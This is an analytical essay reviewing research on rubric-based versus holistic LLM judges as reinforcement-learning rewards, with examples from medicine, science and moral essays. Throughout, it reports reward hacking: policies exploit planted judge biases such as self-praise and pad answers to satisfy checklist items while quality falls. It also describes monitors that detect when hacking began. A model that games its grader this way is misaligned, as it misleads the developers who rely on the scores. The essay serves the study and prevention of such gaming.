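A real judge has many biases at once, and nobody has a full list of them. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their bonus experiments by introducing one known bias at a time, a setup they call CHERRL. They recorded the ordinary score and the bonus separately, so they could see when a 4-billion-parameter policy began to exploit the bonus.

They also measured how strongly each feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. They used an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a bad answer has it. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones.

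| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health care | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health care | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health care | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, the more strongly a feature correlated with good answers, the sooner the policy found the bias toward it. Six runs is a small sample, but the probability that both sets of three would fall in this order by chance is only 1 in 36. The pattern probably arises because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, so a feature that often appears in good answers spreads before the policy has any other reason to use it.

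If this holds for moral essays, a policy will first exploit a judge's bias toward features common in good essays, probably distinctions and thought experiments. Self-praise, such as claims that the essay is rigorous, would take longer to appear but could do more damage. In the health care runs, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

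The planted bonus did not depend on any criterion, so CHERRL counts no more against rubrics than against holistic judgment.

### Noticing the problem during training

Consulting three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubric. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each prompt. Then they calculate how probable those answers are for the same policy with the rubric in view and without it:

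gap = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt, rubric)], per token.

If the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) is −0.6 without the rubric and −0.4 with it, the gap is −0.2. As the gap approaches zero, what the policy writes without the rubric gets closer to what it would write if it could see the rubric.

In the four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The two peaked within 100 steps of each other, while the training score kept rising until the end or close to it. A developer could stop training when the gap stops rising. On the medical prompts with the weak judge, this would have left the panel score at most 0.13% below its best. Stopping at the highest training score would have left it 0.45% to 1.81% below, so training for too long did little harm by this measure.

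In the same test, the untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric. That was about twice the highest score achieved by training with the weak judge when the policy could not see the rubric. The untrained policy could already satisfy most of the criteria, but without the rubric it lacked information about which points would be rewarded.

Wang and colleagues instead used an AI agent that searches the training logs for a change in the policy's behavior. It compares early and late answers, guesses which trick the policy has learned, and looks for the step where it took hold. The better version of the agent came within 20 steps of the right one on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined sampled steps one at a time, each missed three of the six cases. This is unsurprising, because a single answer with a friendly closing phrase looks harmless, and the pattern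 shows only over time.

The self-internalization gap measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, even though the answers had become worse in several ways by then.

### When correct verdicts reward worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained policy with the untrained one on 500 medical prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when judging without it.

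Ratings on a 7-point scale help explain the reversal. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The researchers then classified 12,956 criteria by what they ask the judge to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as listing at least three symptoms, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that require the absence of something, such as false statements or invented facts, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest increase for safety disclaimers. The share of absence criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

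Answers that met more of the presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The *proportion* of claims that were false showed no such link, so the policy may have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues say that these correlations do not establish the cause.

The 78.4% majority might have been smaller with different instructions. The judges had no rubric for the particular question, but their instructions named five general qualities, including conciseness, and said that a long answer with several errors should score below a short accurate one. The effect was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts. Excluding ties, most of the panel, judging without a rubric, favored the untrained policy in 57% of comparisons there, compared with 82% on the original prompts.

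Using the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the decline in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science. But even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

### Do moral rubrics have the same imbalance?

Nobody seems to have sorted the criteria in moral rubrics by whether they check for the presence or the absence of something. All six criteria in the sample rubric for the essay on eating animals reward presence. Few of MoReBench's criteria have negative weights, but the sign of a weight is only a rough guide to what a criterion checks. A positive criterion may ask whether the conclusion fits the values discussed, which requires a judge to look for an error. Mahmoud and colleagues would probably have counted such a criterion as checking for absence. My best guess is that MoReBench's imbalance toward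 presence is smaller than RubricHub's but still large.

 The scales that Cooper and colleagues use are better balanced, because correctness and dead weight apply to everything in the text.

Padding would also harm moral essays, but in a different way from medical answers, where an extra claim may be false. An extra moral consideration is usually true and slightly relevant, but an essay that lists twelve of them can give the one that matters only a single sentence. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that under the usual weighted sum, a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones.

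### An equivocation nobody foresaw

Suppose that a policy supports the essay's central premise like this:

1. Whatever does an animal no harm does it no wrong.
2. Painless killing does an animal no harm, since the animal feels nothing.
3. So painless killing does an animal no wrong.

The argument equivocates on "harm". The first premise is plausible only if harm includes losing a good future, and the second is true only if harm means pain. But the essay gives a reason for its premise, and if it also included a definition, an example, an objection and a reply, it could earn full marks on the sample rubric.

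No list can name every such fallacy in advance, so the obvious remedy is a catch-all criterion. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this with the same medical data and initial policy as Mahmoud and colleagues. They added one criterion requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and another requiring every claim to be correct. They also tried giving prohibitions more weight, checking answers sentence by sentence, and replacing the rubric score with a judge's overall preference. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained policy with the initial policy, without a rubric.

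| What the training score rewarded | Wins against the untrained policy | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard criteria | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Standard criteria plus two catch-alls | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Standard criteria with heavier prohibitions | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Criteria plus a sentence-by-sentence check | 68.0% | 3,533 |
| Overall preference | 65.4% | 3,584 |

The catch-alls made almost no difference. One plausible reason is that a long answer nearly always has a flaw somewhere. If all 16 drafts in a group fail a criterion, or a lenient judge passes them all, the criterion cannot affect which drafts GRPO reinforces.

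The sentence-by-sentence check gives a more detailed signal. For each criterion, a judge identifies the sentences that help meet it and splits one unit of credit equally among them. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold the judge sets for that answer. Precision is the proportion of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The training score is the harmonic mean of precision and the usual rubric score, so it is low if either is low. An answer with a rubric score of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 gets 0.32, while the ordinary average would be 0.5.

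GPT-5.4 had the same instructions as the panel in the earlier study, and those instructions favor the short, accurate answers that this method rewards. However, the method did even better, at 84.8%, when Ryu and colleagues used different instructions. The result for overall preference shows that a holistic judgment can avoid a failure that ruined the standard rubric. Comparing each answer with one from the untrained policy helped the judge, as did instructions to consider coverage, necessity and correctness.

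None of this would reliably catch the equivocation, because the fault lies in how the premises fit together. Each premise is necessary to the argument and true on one reading, so a check that examines each sentence separately could pass both.

Another option is to find and fix a rubric's loopholes before training begins. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a second model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a third revises the rubric to detect it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. In tests where one of two answers was known to be better, grading with the resulting rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method.

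An attacker might well think of the argument about harm, and the revised rubric could then require the essay to use "harm" in one sense throughout. But the second model would first have to recognize the fallacy, and Claude Opus 4 misjudged a similar problem by reading a hidden "ought" into the premise about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. A more general criterion could require that the conclusion follow with every term keeping its meaning. This would cover equivocations that no attacker had thought of, but the judge would have to assess the reasoning as a whole, which is much of what holistic judgment involves.

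### The case for better criteria

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude more optimistically in *Chasing the Tail* that rubric scores can substantially reduce over-optimization. They start with a mathematical argument about which grading mistakes matter. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of a response by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is its score and β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, responses in the top tenth of scores get 63% of the probability, and those in the bottom tenth get less than 0.01%. A grader can therefore misrank bad responses with little effect on training, but it must rank the best ones correctly.

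Ordinary rubrics are poor at this because good answers often tie. In one medical example, two strong answers both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 compared them and added several criteria to the rubric, including one about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27. The full method repeats this step with the highest-scoring answers from a varied set of strong models.

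The gains are real, but the baseline matters. In long training runs, policies trained on unrefined rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics held up much longer. That comparison is between two kinds of rubric. The only holistic baseline is a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's preferences, and Zhang and colleagues report only its final results. On medical prompts, the win rates against a fixed opponent were:

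| Source of the training score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unrefined rubric | 21.7% |
| Reward model trained on the policy's own answers | 26.8% |
| Reward model trained on those and a stronger model's answers | 30.7% |
| Most refined rubric | 34.4% |

A rubric written in one go did worse than the overall score, but a carefully refined one did better. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the table mostly shows how well each method conveys GPT-4.1's own preferences. On HealthBench, which is more independent, the most refined rubric also did better, scoring 0.351 against 0.304 for the better of the two reward models.

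These results are compatible with those of Mahmoud and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues started from a less polished model, which won only 10.8% of comparisons before training and could improve a lot by covering more points. They also told GPT-4.1 to ignore length, whereas the panel's instructions penalized padding. Both studies found that unrefined criteria become unreliable under optimization. Refinement postpones the decline but may not correct the bias toward adding content, since only 6.6% of the changes to the medical rubrics added penalties or prohibitions.

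Refining a moral rubric this way would require a model or an expert to judge which of two very good essays is better and explain why. Even after refinement, the medical rubrics matched GPT-4.1's judgment on fewer than half of the pairs of strong answers, with ties counted as failures. Moral essays would probably be harder, because the difference between two strong essays may depend on how compelling a reader finds an intuition.

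## Adding up criterion scores or scoring the list as a whole

The sample rubric for the essay on eating animals has a total weight of 9. Essay A states its conclusion, defines its terms and supports its central premise, which earns it 5/9. Essay B meets every criterion except supporting its central premise, and earns 6/9. A weighted sum therefore ranks the essay with the unsupported premise higher.

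Now suppose the criteria are grouped, and an essay earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. The conclusion, the definitions and the central premise form one group, the objection and its reply form another, and the illustrative case is on its own. Essay A still scores 5/9, but Essay B falls to 4/9 because it doesn't support its premise and so also loses the credit for its conclusion and definitions.

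The verdicts on the individual criteria are the same whether the grader adds up the criterion scores or scores the list as a whole. Several research groups have trained policies against scores that differ mainly in how they combine the criteria. These experiments are the most direct test so far of whether scoring criteria separately makes a rubric easy to exploit.

### Why a sum favors the easy criteria

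Let sᵢ be 1 if a text meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ be the criterion's weight. Additive aggregation, the usual method, computes

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ.

Conjunctive aggregation first sorts the criteria into groups. If Wₖ is the combined weight of group k, then

score = Σ [Wₖ × (product of the sᵢ in group k)] ÷ Σ Wₖ.

The product is 1 only if the text meets every criterion in the group. A criterion that describes a fault counts as met when the text does not have that fault. Cooper and colleagues' product of strength and centrality is also conjunctive, because a zero on either scale makes the product zero. In whole-list aggregation, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit, a single rating from the judge replaces the formula.

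*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* works out what each formula rewards. Let pᵢ be the chance that the policy's text meets criterion i. Under a sum, raising pᵢ raises the expected score at the constant rate wᵢ ÷ Σ w, whatever else the text does. Under conjunctive aggregation, if the criteria hold independently of one another, the rate is

∂E[score]/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ ÷ Σ W) × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria j in the group).

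Meeting a criterion more often therefore raises the expected score only in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group is met. Suppose a policy states its conclusion in 95% of essays, defines its terms in 90% and supports the central premise in 10%. When the criterion scores are added up, the rate of increase is 0.111 for defining terms and 0.333 for supporting the premise. With the grouping above, the rate falls to 0.053 for defining terms and rises to 0.475 for supporting the premise.

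A higher rate doesn't guarantee that training will find the harder behavior. Only 8.6% of this policy's essays would meet all three criteria in the most important group, so in about half of all sets of eight drafts, none would earn credit for that group. Those criteria would then give GRPO no training signal. Strength in one group can also offset weakness in another, so an essay that fails everything else still earns 1/9 for its illustrative case.

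The ranking also depends on how the criteria are grouped. If the premise, the objection and the reply formed one group and the conclusion and terms another, Essay A would score 2/9 and Essay B 3/9. That grouping is defensible, because a premise is arguably not well supported until the essay has answered the main objection to it. With conjunctive scoring, part of the judgment about what makes an argument good moves from the judge to whoever groups the criteria.

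### The same medical criteria, combined in four ways

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on medical prompts and rubrics from RubricHub. Each setup had three runs with different random seeds, each lasting 300 steps of GRPO. A small model, Doubao-mini, supplied the training scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another company, graded the finished policies in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's long, question-specific checklists, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on the held-out physician criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

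They trained policies on the sum, the whole-list rating and two versions of conjunctive scoring. One version sorts the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, into two to five groups. The other, the researchers' own method ProRubric, rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a failure clause, a sentence describing something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

| Training score | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
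|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of separate verdicts | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped verbatim | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One rating over the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Training on the sum raised coverage and cut appropriateness by more than half. One prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in a wordy answer. The ProRubric policy's reply was half as long and met both.

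Each of the other three methods recovered between 9 and 11 of the 28 points lost, and the differences among them are too small to rank them. A second evaluator, GPT-5.6-luna, also rated all three above the sum, but with verbatim grouping first and ProRubric last. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the pattern was the same and the gaps were wider, with scores of 29.5 for the sum, 45.8 for ProRubric and 47.6 for the whole-list rating.

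Two variants of ProRubric suggest that the strict all-or-nothing rule doesn't explain the good results. Appropriateness was 36.3 when the judge could award partial credit for each group, and 36.9 when all the criteria formed a single group. Coverage was lower with a single group, probably because about two-thirds of the sets of drafts received identical scores, which gave the policy nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore don't claim that strict conjunction is the better rule. In all the successful methods, no criterion earns points alone.

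The judge read each group of criteria under an instruction that everything in it must hold, and returned one verdict for the group rather than separate verdicts that a formula then multiplied. Verbatim grouping therefore changed how the judge read the criteria as well as how the score added up, and each group verdict was a small holistic judgment. The experiment is evidence against scoring criteria separately and adding the results, but not against writing criteria down.

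The judge who gave a single rating still saw the whole checklist, so the 36.7 doesn't measure how well an unaided overall impression works. Gunjal and colleagues tested that by training policies on HealthBench prompts and scoring them on 1,000 others. Policies trained on 1-to-10 ratings scored 23.9% when the judge saw no rubric and 35.9% when it saw one. Part of this gain came from information in the rubrics, which a stronger model had written using a reference answer. When the rubrics were written without a reference answer, the score was 32.0%, about the same as when the judge saw the reference answer but no rubric (31.7%). In their main comparisons, rating the list as a whole also did better overall than the weighted sum. But the final scores came from HealthBench's own checklists, so they would not have shown a fall in appropriateness like the one above.

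Every training method in the table scored below the untrained policy's 54.1. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, since the untrained policy gives cautious answers that miss most of the checklist. That is partly right, but two judges who compared answers without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric training had helped. Leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy to the ProRubric policy in 33% of comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna did in 80%. Both preferred the untrained policy to the one trained on the sum, in 66% and 94% of comparisons respectively.

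Appropriateness also fell faster under the sum. In a repeat of the training runs, the policy trained on the sum dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8. The ProRubric policy was still at 50.3 after 50 steps but ended at 35.3. The researchers attribute the remaining decline to the sum across groups, which still rewards adding material.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge, agreed with physicians less than the average physician did (a balanced F1 of 0.62 versus 0.65), and it was weakest on complex answers. This limits how literally a score of 36.8 can be taken, though the same judge graded every policy.

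### Length, weights and drift

The policies trained on the sum wrote four times as much as the untrained one, but their long answers are probably more a symptom of the problem than its cause. Halving the maximum length made their answers 42% shorter and left appropriateness at 27.1. The policy trained on the whole-list rating wrote almost as much as the one trained on the sum and scored 10.7 points higher.

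Another possible fix is to give important criteria more weight. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before. This is weaker evidence against weights than it looks, because the medical rubrics have around thirty criteria. Even with triple weight, a critical criterion makes up only about a tenth of the total, whereas support for the central premise makes up a third of the sample essay rubric.

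A criterion's nominal weight can also differ from its actual influence on the score. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the judge reports how confident it is that a text meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted sum of these numbers. A criterion's influence is then its weight times its *gain*, the difference between the judge's average score for texts that meet it and for texts that don't. Suppose a judge easily detects whether a text includes an illustrative example, giving 0.95 when it does and 0.05 when it doesn't, but is unsure whether a premise is supported, giving 0.6 when it is and 0.4 when it isn't. If the example has a weight of 1 and support for the premise has a weight of 3, their influences are 0.9 (1 × 0.9) and 0.6 (3 × 0.2), so the score rewards the example more despite its lower weight.

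Rescaling every criterion to the same gain made rankings worse. With one judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75% to 70%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's noise. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by capping how much any one criterion can separate two answers. Of the methods they compared, training on this capped sum gave the best result on WritingBench, a test of long-form writing.

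A third control penalized the policy for drifting from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. With the sum, a mild penalty left appropriateness at 27.9 and removed most of the gain in coverage. A strong penalty raised appropriateness to 49.3, but the resulting policy barely differed from the untrained one. The penalty worked better with ProRubric. The mild setting kept appropriateness at 48.0 and coverage at 30.5, which looks like a better compromise than anything in the table. The researchers had predicted that ProRubric would lead the sum by at least 10 points under the weakest penalty and at least 5 under the strongest. The first prediction held, and the second narrowly failed.

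They also fine-tuned the model to imitate answers released with RubricHub, each of which had the highest rubric score of six candidates. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained level. The comparison is imperfect because the answers didn't come from the policy itself, but the result is consistent with the idea that a rubric score can work for choosing among a few drafts and still fail when a model is trained against it for hundreds of steps.

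One result suggests that aggregation explains only part of the reversal between judges with and without a rubric. The researchers added a single criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the ordinary sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with verbatim grouping. With the whole-list rating it reached 44.1. Some improvement was to be expected, since the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physician criteria. The catch-all criteria that Ryu and colleagues tried had almost no effect. Weight may explain the difference, since the new criterion was worth between a fifth and a half as much as the entire original checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed the reversal to missing criteria, which also seems partly right.

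### What the scores reward before any training

The researchers also made small edits to the untrained policy's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how each training score changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Sum | Grouped verbatim | Whole-list rating | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
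| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Adding up criterion scores heavily rewards mentioning an item and doesn't penalize a dangerous recommendation. A policy could drop the key advice, name one extra item and still gain more than six points overall. Scoring the list as a whole removes most of the reward for naming items. It also penalizes the needless test, which no criterion forbids, so the judge evidently used knowledge that wasn't on the list.

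The third row is more worrying, because deleting the most important advice lowers the score by about two points at most under every method, hardly more than a harmless paraphrase changes it. Combining the criteria differently did much more to stop empty additions from raising scores than to make scores fall when a decision was missing. The equivalent edit to a moral essay would delete the support for its central premise, and a judge who charitably fills in missing steps may not notice that either.

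### Strict groups and mistaken verdicts

If separate verdicts are the problem, a designer could still keep them and apply a stricter formula. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tested this. They had a model mark which criteria depend on which others. A reply to an objection, for instance, deserves credit only if the essay has stated the objection. They then trained policies with three formulas on the same criteria. One was a plain sum. In *hard gating*, a criterion earns nothing if one it depends on has failed. In their own method, GEAR, it keeps part of its credit:

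adjusted score = judge's score × [q + (1 − q) × λ],

where q is the adjusted probability that the earlier criterion holds and λ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. By default λ is 0.6 for a weak dependency and 0.2 for a strong one. (With several earlier criteria, the bracketed terms multiply.) Suppose the judge is 90% sure that an essay replies to an objection but only 20% sure that it has stated one. The reply earns 0.9 under the sum, nothing under hard gating and, with a strong dependency, about 0.32 under GEAR.

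Hard gating did worse than the plain sum. Averaged over medical, writing and legal benchmarks, one policy scored 66.4 with the sum, 64.0 with hard gating and 72.6 with GEAR, and the order was the same for a second policy. Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gating discards valid credit when the judge is wrong about the earlier criterion. These are all rubric scores, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* rubric scores rose while appropriateness collapsed. Human raters preferred GEAR's answers to the sum's in 73% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but they were not domain experts and rated how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric.

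In the medical study, by contrast, verbatim grouping raised coverage slightly above what the sum achieved. The policies and rubrics differ, so the comparison isn't proof, but it suggests that conjunction works better when a judge reads the criteria together than when a formula multiplies separate verdicts. Separate verdicts are usually meant to prevent halo effects, in which a good overall impression lifts the verdict on every criterion. For this reason, *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, calls the judge separately for each criterion. Separate calls make the verdicts more independent, but a strict formula that multiplies those verdicts also compounds their errors.

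*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying et al., 2026) shows how fast wrongful failures accumulate when a text must pass every check. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good texts, and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of good texts pass all ten. In the paper, a model wrote ten checks for whether an answer is faithful to its sources, and these were applied to answers that human annotators had called faithful. When the checks were used as a checklist and every one had to pass, 41% of the answers were accepted. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave one verdict, it accepted 75%. A judge with no checks accepted 81%, but it caught 88% of the unfaithful answers, compared with 95% for the checklist.

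Many of the wrongful failures came from checks that demanded too much, such as one that prohibited any inference the source didn't directly support. On another task with six well-chosen checks, the acceptance rates for correct reports were almost the same with the checklist (96%) and the paragraph (98%). So reading a list as a whole mostly helps when the list contains bad criteria. Moral rubrics may well contain them, given that Zhu and Lazar's model judge marked 44% of MoReBench's criteria for rewriting. A judge who reads the whole list can disregard a criterion that fits only one line of argument, but a lenient judge can also use that freedom to excuse a fatal flaw.

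### Science, dialogue and writing

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison in other fields. These fields had no physician criteria, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied four general ones: whether the answer deals with the main request first, adapts to the person's situation, includes only helpful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Field | Change after training on the sum | Change after training with ProRubric | Lead of the whole-list rating over the sum |
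|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | not tested on these criteria |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 0.5 to 3.2 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 5.1 to 5.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 7.6 (one run) |

The whole-list rating recovered most of the loss in dialogue but little in science, where verbatim grouping also recovered little. The researchers think that a long list of substantive requirements, such as deriving a threshold energy from a conservation law, is too much for a judge to check in a single reading. ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points in science, so the wording of the criteria mattered there as well as how they were combined.

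On writing tasks, training on the plain sum improved the held-out score considerably. Two judges without a rubric also preferred the trained policy in nearly every comparison. So training on a weighted sum of separate criterion scores doesn't always harm a policy, even over 300 steps.

The edits explain part of the pattern. Naming an item without discussing it raised scores by 7.3 points in medicine and 2.4 in dialogue, but had no detectable effect in writing or science. Adding relevant but unrequested material raised scores in every field, from 10.8 points in science to 22.7 in medicine. This can account for the science policy's long, unfocused answers, but not for the result in writing, where extra material added 18.9 points and the policy still improved. The writing policy may integrate the material instead of appending it, though the researchers leave this open. The rubrics also differ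 between fields. Those for science have about 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the others have 27 to 32, all positive. Four fields are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

The science results also depend heavily on the reference judge. When comparing answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the policy trained on the sum in 99% of comparisons with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained policy in 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the trained policy's answers higher for being more complete, while GPT-5.6-luna judged that the added completeness did not justify the length.

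### Are moral essays more like medicine or more like writing?

Nobody has run this experiment on moral essays, so we have to infer the result by comparing them with other tasks. In medicine, one failure can make a whole answer unacceptable. Good advice about fluids doesn't make up for failing to say clearly that the patient needs an ambulance. In writing, strengths can more easily make up for weaknesses, and a story with flat dialogue can still be worth reading for its plot.

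The essay on eating animals is like medicine because its conclusion depends on the premise about painless killing, and an example of a happy hen can't replace support for that premise. Other moral essays offer several independent reasons. An author might argue that a painless death does the animal no wrong and, separately, that farming gives animals good lives they wouldn't otherwise have had. If the first argument fails, the second may still be enough to support the conclusion, so compensation is legitimate. A group that required both arguments to succeed would wrongly fail the essay. GEAR can't represent this either, because its dependencies can only reduce credit and can't let one criterion make up for another.

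Whoever writes a fixed rubric must decide in advance whether the reasons work together or separately, but this will vary between essays on the same question. A judge who reads the whole essay can see which structure it has. This is probably the best reason to prefer a whole-list rating for moral arguments, but it is inferred from how arguments work, and no training result supports it.

The science results count against scoring the list as a whole. A judge has to follow the reasoning to check whether an argument "supports the premise on which the conclusion rests", so this criterion is more like deriving a threshold energy than mentioning hydration. If scoring the whole list at once overburdens judges in science, it may do the same with moral arguments. One remedy is to give the judge few criteria, or to have it give a separate verdict on the central inference and one overall rating on the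 rest.

A rubric's structure may matter as much as its subject. MoReBench's long lists of mostly positive criteria look a lot like the medical rubrics, and a policy can satisfy some of them just by naming a fact. A policy trained on the sum of such criteria would probably end up like the medical policies, even if moral essays are more like writing tasks than medical ones.

### Why accuracy on fixed texts does not settle the matter

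Far more studies compare judges on fixed texts than train policies against those judges. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared judging an answer claim by claim (atomic) with judging it as a whole using a short rubric (holistic). The judge decided whether a reference text supported the answer fully, partly or not at all. On ASQA, where questions are ambiguous and a full answer covers several readings, the holistic judge was 7 to 16 points more accurate with each of four models. On QAMPARI, where answers are lists, it was 2 to 7 points more accurate. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the atomic judge matched the holistic judge or beat it by up to 3 points.

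The difference comes from what each dataset counts as a mistake. The faulty answers on ASQA and QAMPARI leave things out, and a judge who checks only the claims an answer makes doesn't check for what is missing. When Zhang had the judge split up the *reference* and look for each part in the answer, accuracy on ASQA rose to 87–98%, well above the holistic judge. A rubric for essays is more like that version than the atomic one, because it lists in advance what an essay should contain. With the criterion in front of them, a judge would notice Essay B's missing support, which they would miss if they checked only B's own sentences.

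Even this ordering depends on the labels. Zhang relabeled 60 of the answers by hand with a more relaxed standard, under which a correct but incomplete answer counted as supported. The atomic judge then did slightly better than the holistic one, and the judge that split up the reference came last. Experts may disagree about whether leaving out an objection is a fault in a moral essay, so a judge's measured accuracy would depend on which experts supplied the labels.

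Other studies of fixed texts disagree about how much a rubric's details matter. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the criteria and verdicts the same and tried four ways of weighting and nesting the sum. Accuracy at picking the better of two answers changed by less than 2 points. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that the criteria themselves had large effects. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote from the prompt alone reduced its accuracy on a difficult benchmark from 55.6% to 42.9%. Splitting broad criteria into finer ones, discarding misleading ones and reducing the weight of those that overlap raised it to 73.3%. Policies trained on the refined rubrics also improved on two outside benchmarks. This study is the best evidence for finer decomposition.

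A small change in a judge's accuracy can still go with a large change under optimization, because an optimizer favors the texts the judge scores highest, however rare they are in a benchmark. Suppose a judge is right about 98% of ordinary drafts but gives its highest marks to the other 2%, all of them bad essays with a certain kind of thought experiment. In best-of-100 sampling, the chance that at least one draft is of that kind is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the judge will then choose such a draft. A second judge calls each draft good or bad and is wrong at random 20% of the time. If half the drafts are good, a draft picked from those it calls good will be good 80% of the time. The first judge is therefore nearly useless as a training score, even though it looks far better on a benchmark.

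The editing test shows which changes raise a score, and it takes little effort to run after measuring accuracy and before training a policy. For moral essays, researchers could delete the support for a central premise, name an objection without answering it, or repeat a point in new words, then compare how much each edit changes the sum, the grouped score and the whole-list rating. No published study seems to have done this yet.

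## How models exploit overall judgments

The CHERRL experiments are evidence against relying on an overall verdict's unstated standard to make it safer than a checklist. Whether its noisy scores make it safer depends on what other errors those scores contain.

### Random error and shared bias

Suppose a policy writes 100 essays on eating animals and a judge picks the one with the highest overall score. Let q be an essay's quality, measured in standard deviations from the average draft. If quality follows a normal distribution and the judge sees it perfectly, the chosen essay will on average be 2.51 standard deviations better than a random one. A real judge makes mistakes, so

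score = q + e,

where e is random error that has nothing to do with the text. If q and e both have a variance of 1, the score has a variance of 2, and the winner's score is on average 2.51 × √2 = 3.55 above the mean. Half of that, 1.77, is quality, and the other half is luck. Averaging four judges whose errors are independent cuts the error variance to a quarter, and the gain in quality rises to 2.51 ÷ √1.25 = 2.24.

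Now suppose that the judge also likes a confident tone. Let b be how confident an essay sounds, and suppose that each unit of confidence costs c units of quality, perhaps because a writer who wants to sound certain leaves out the awkward objections. Then

score = q + b + e
true quality = q − cb.

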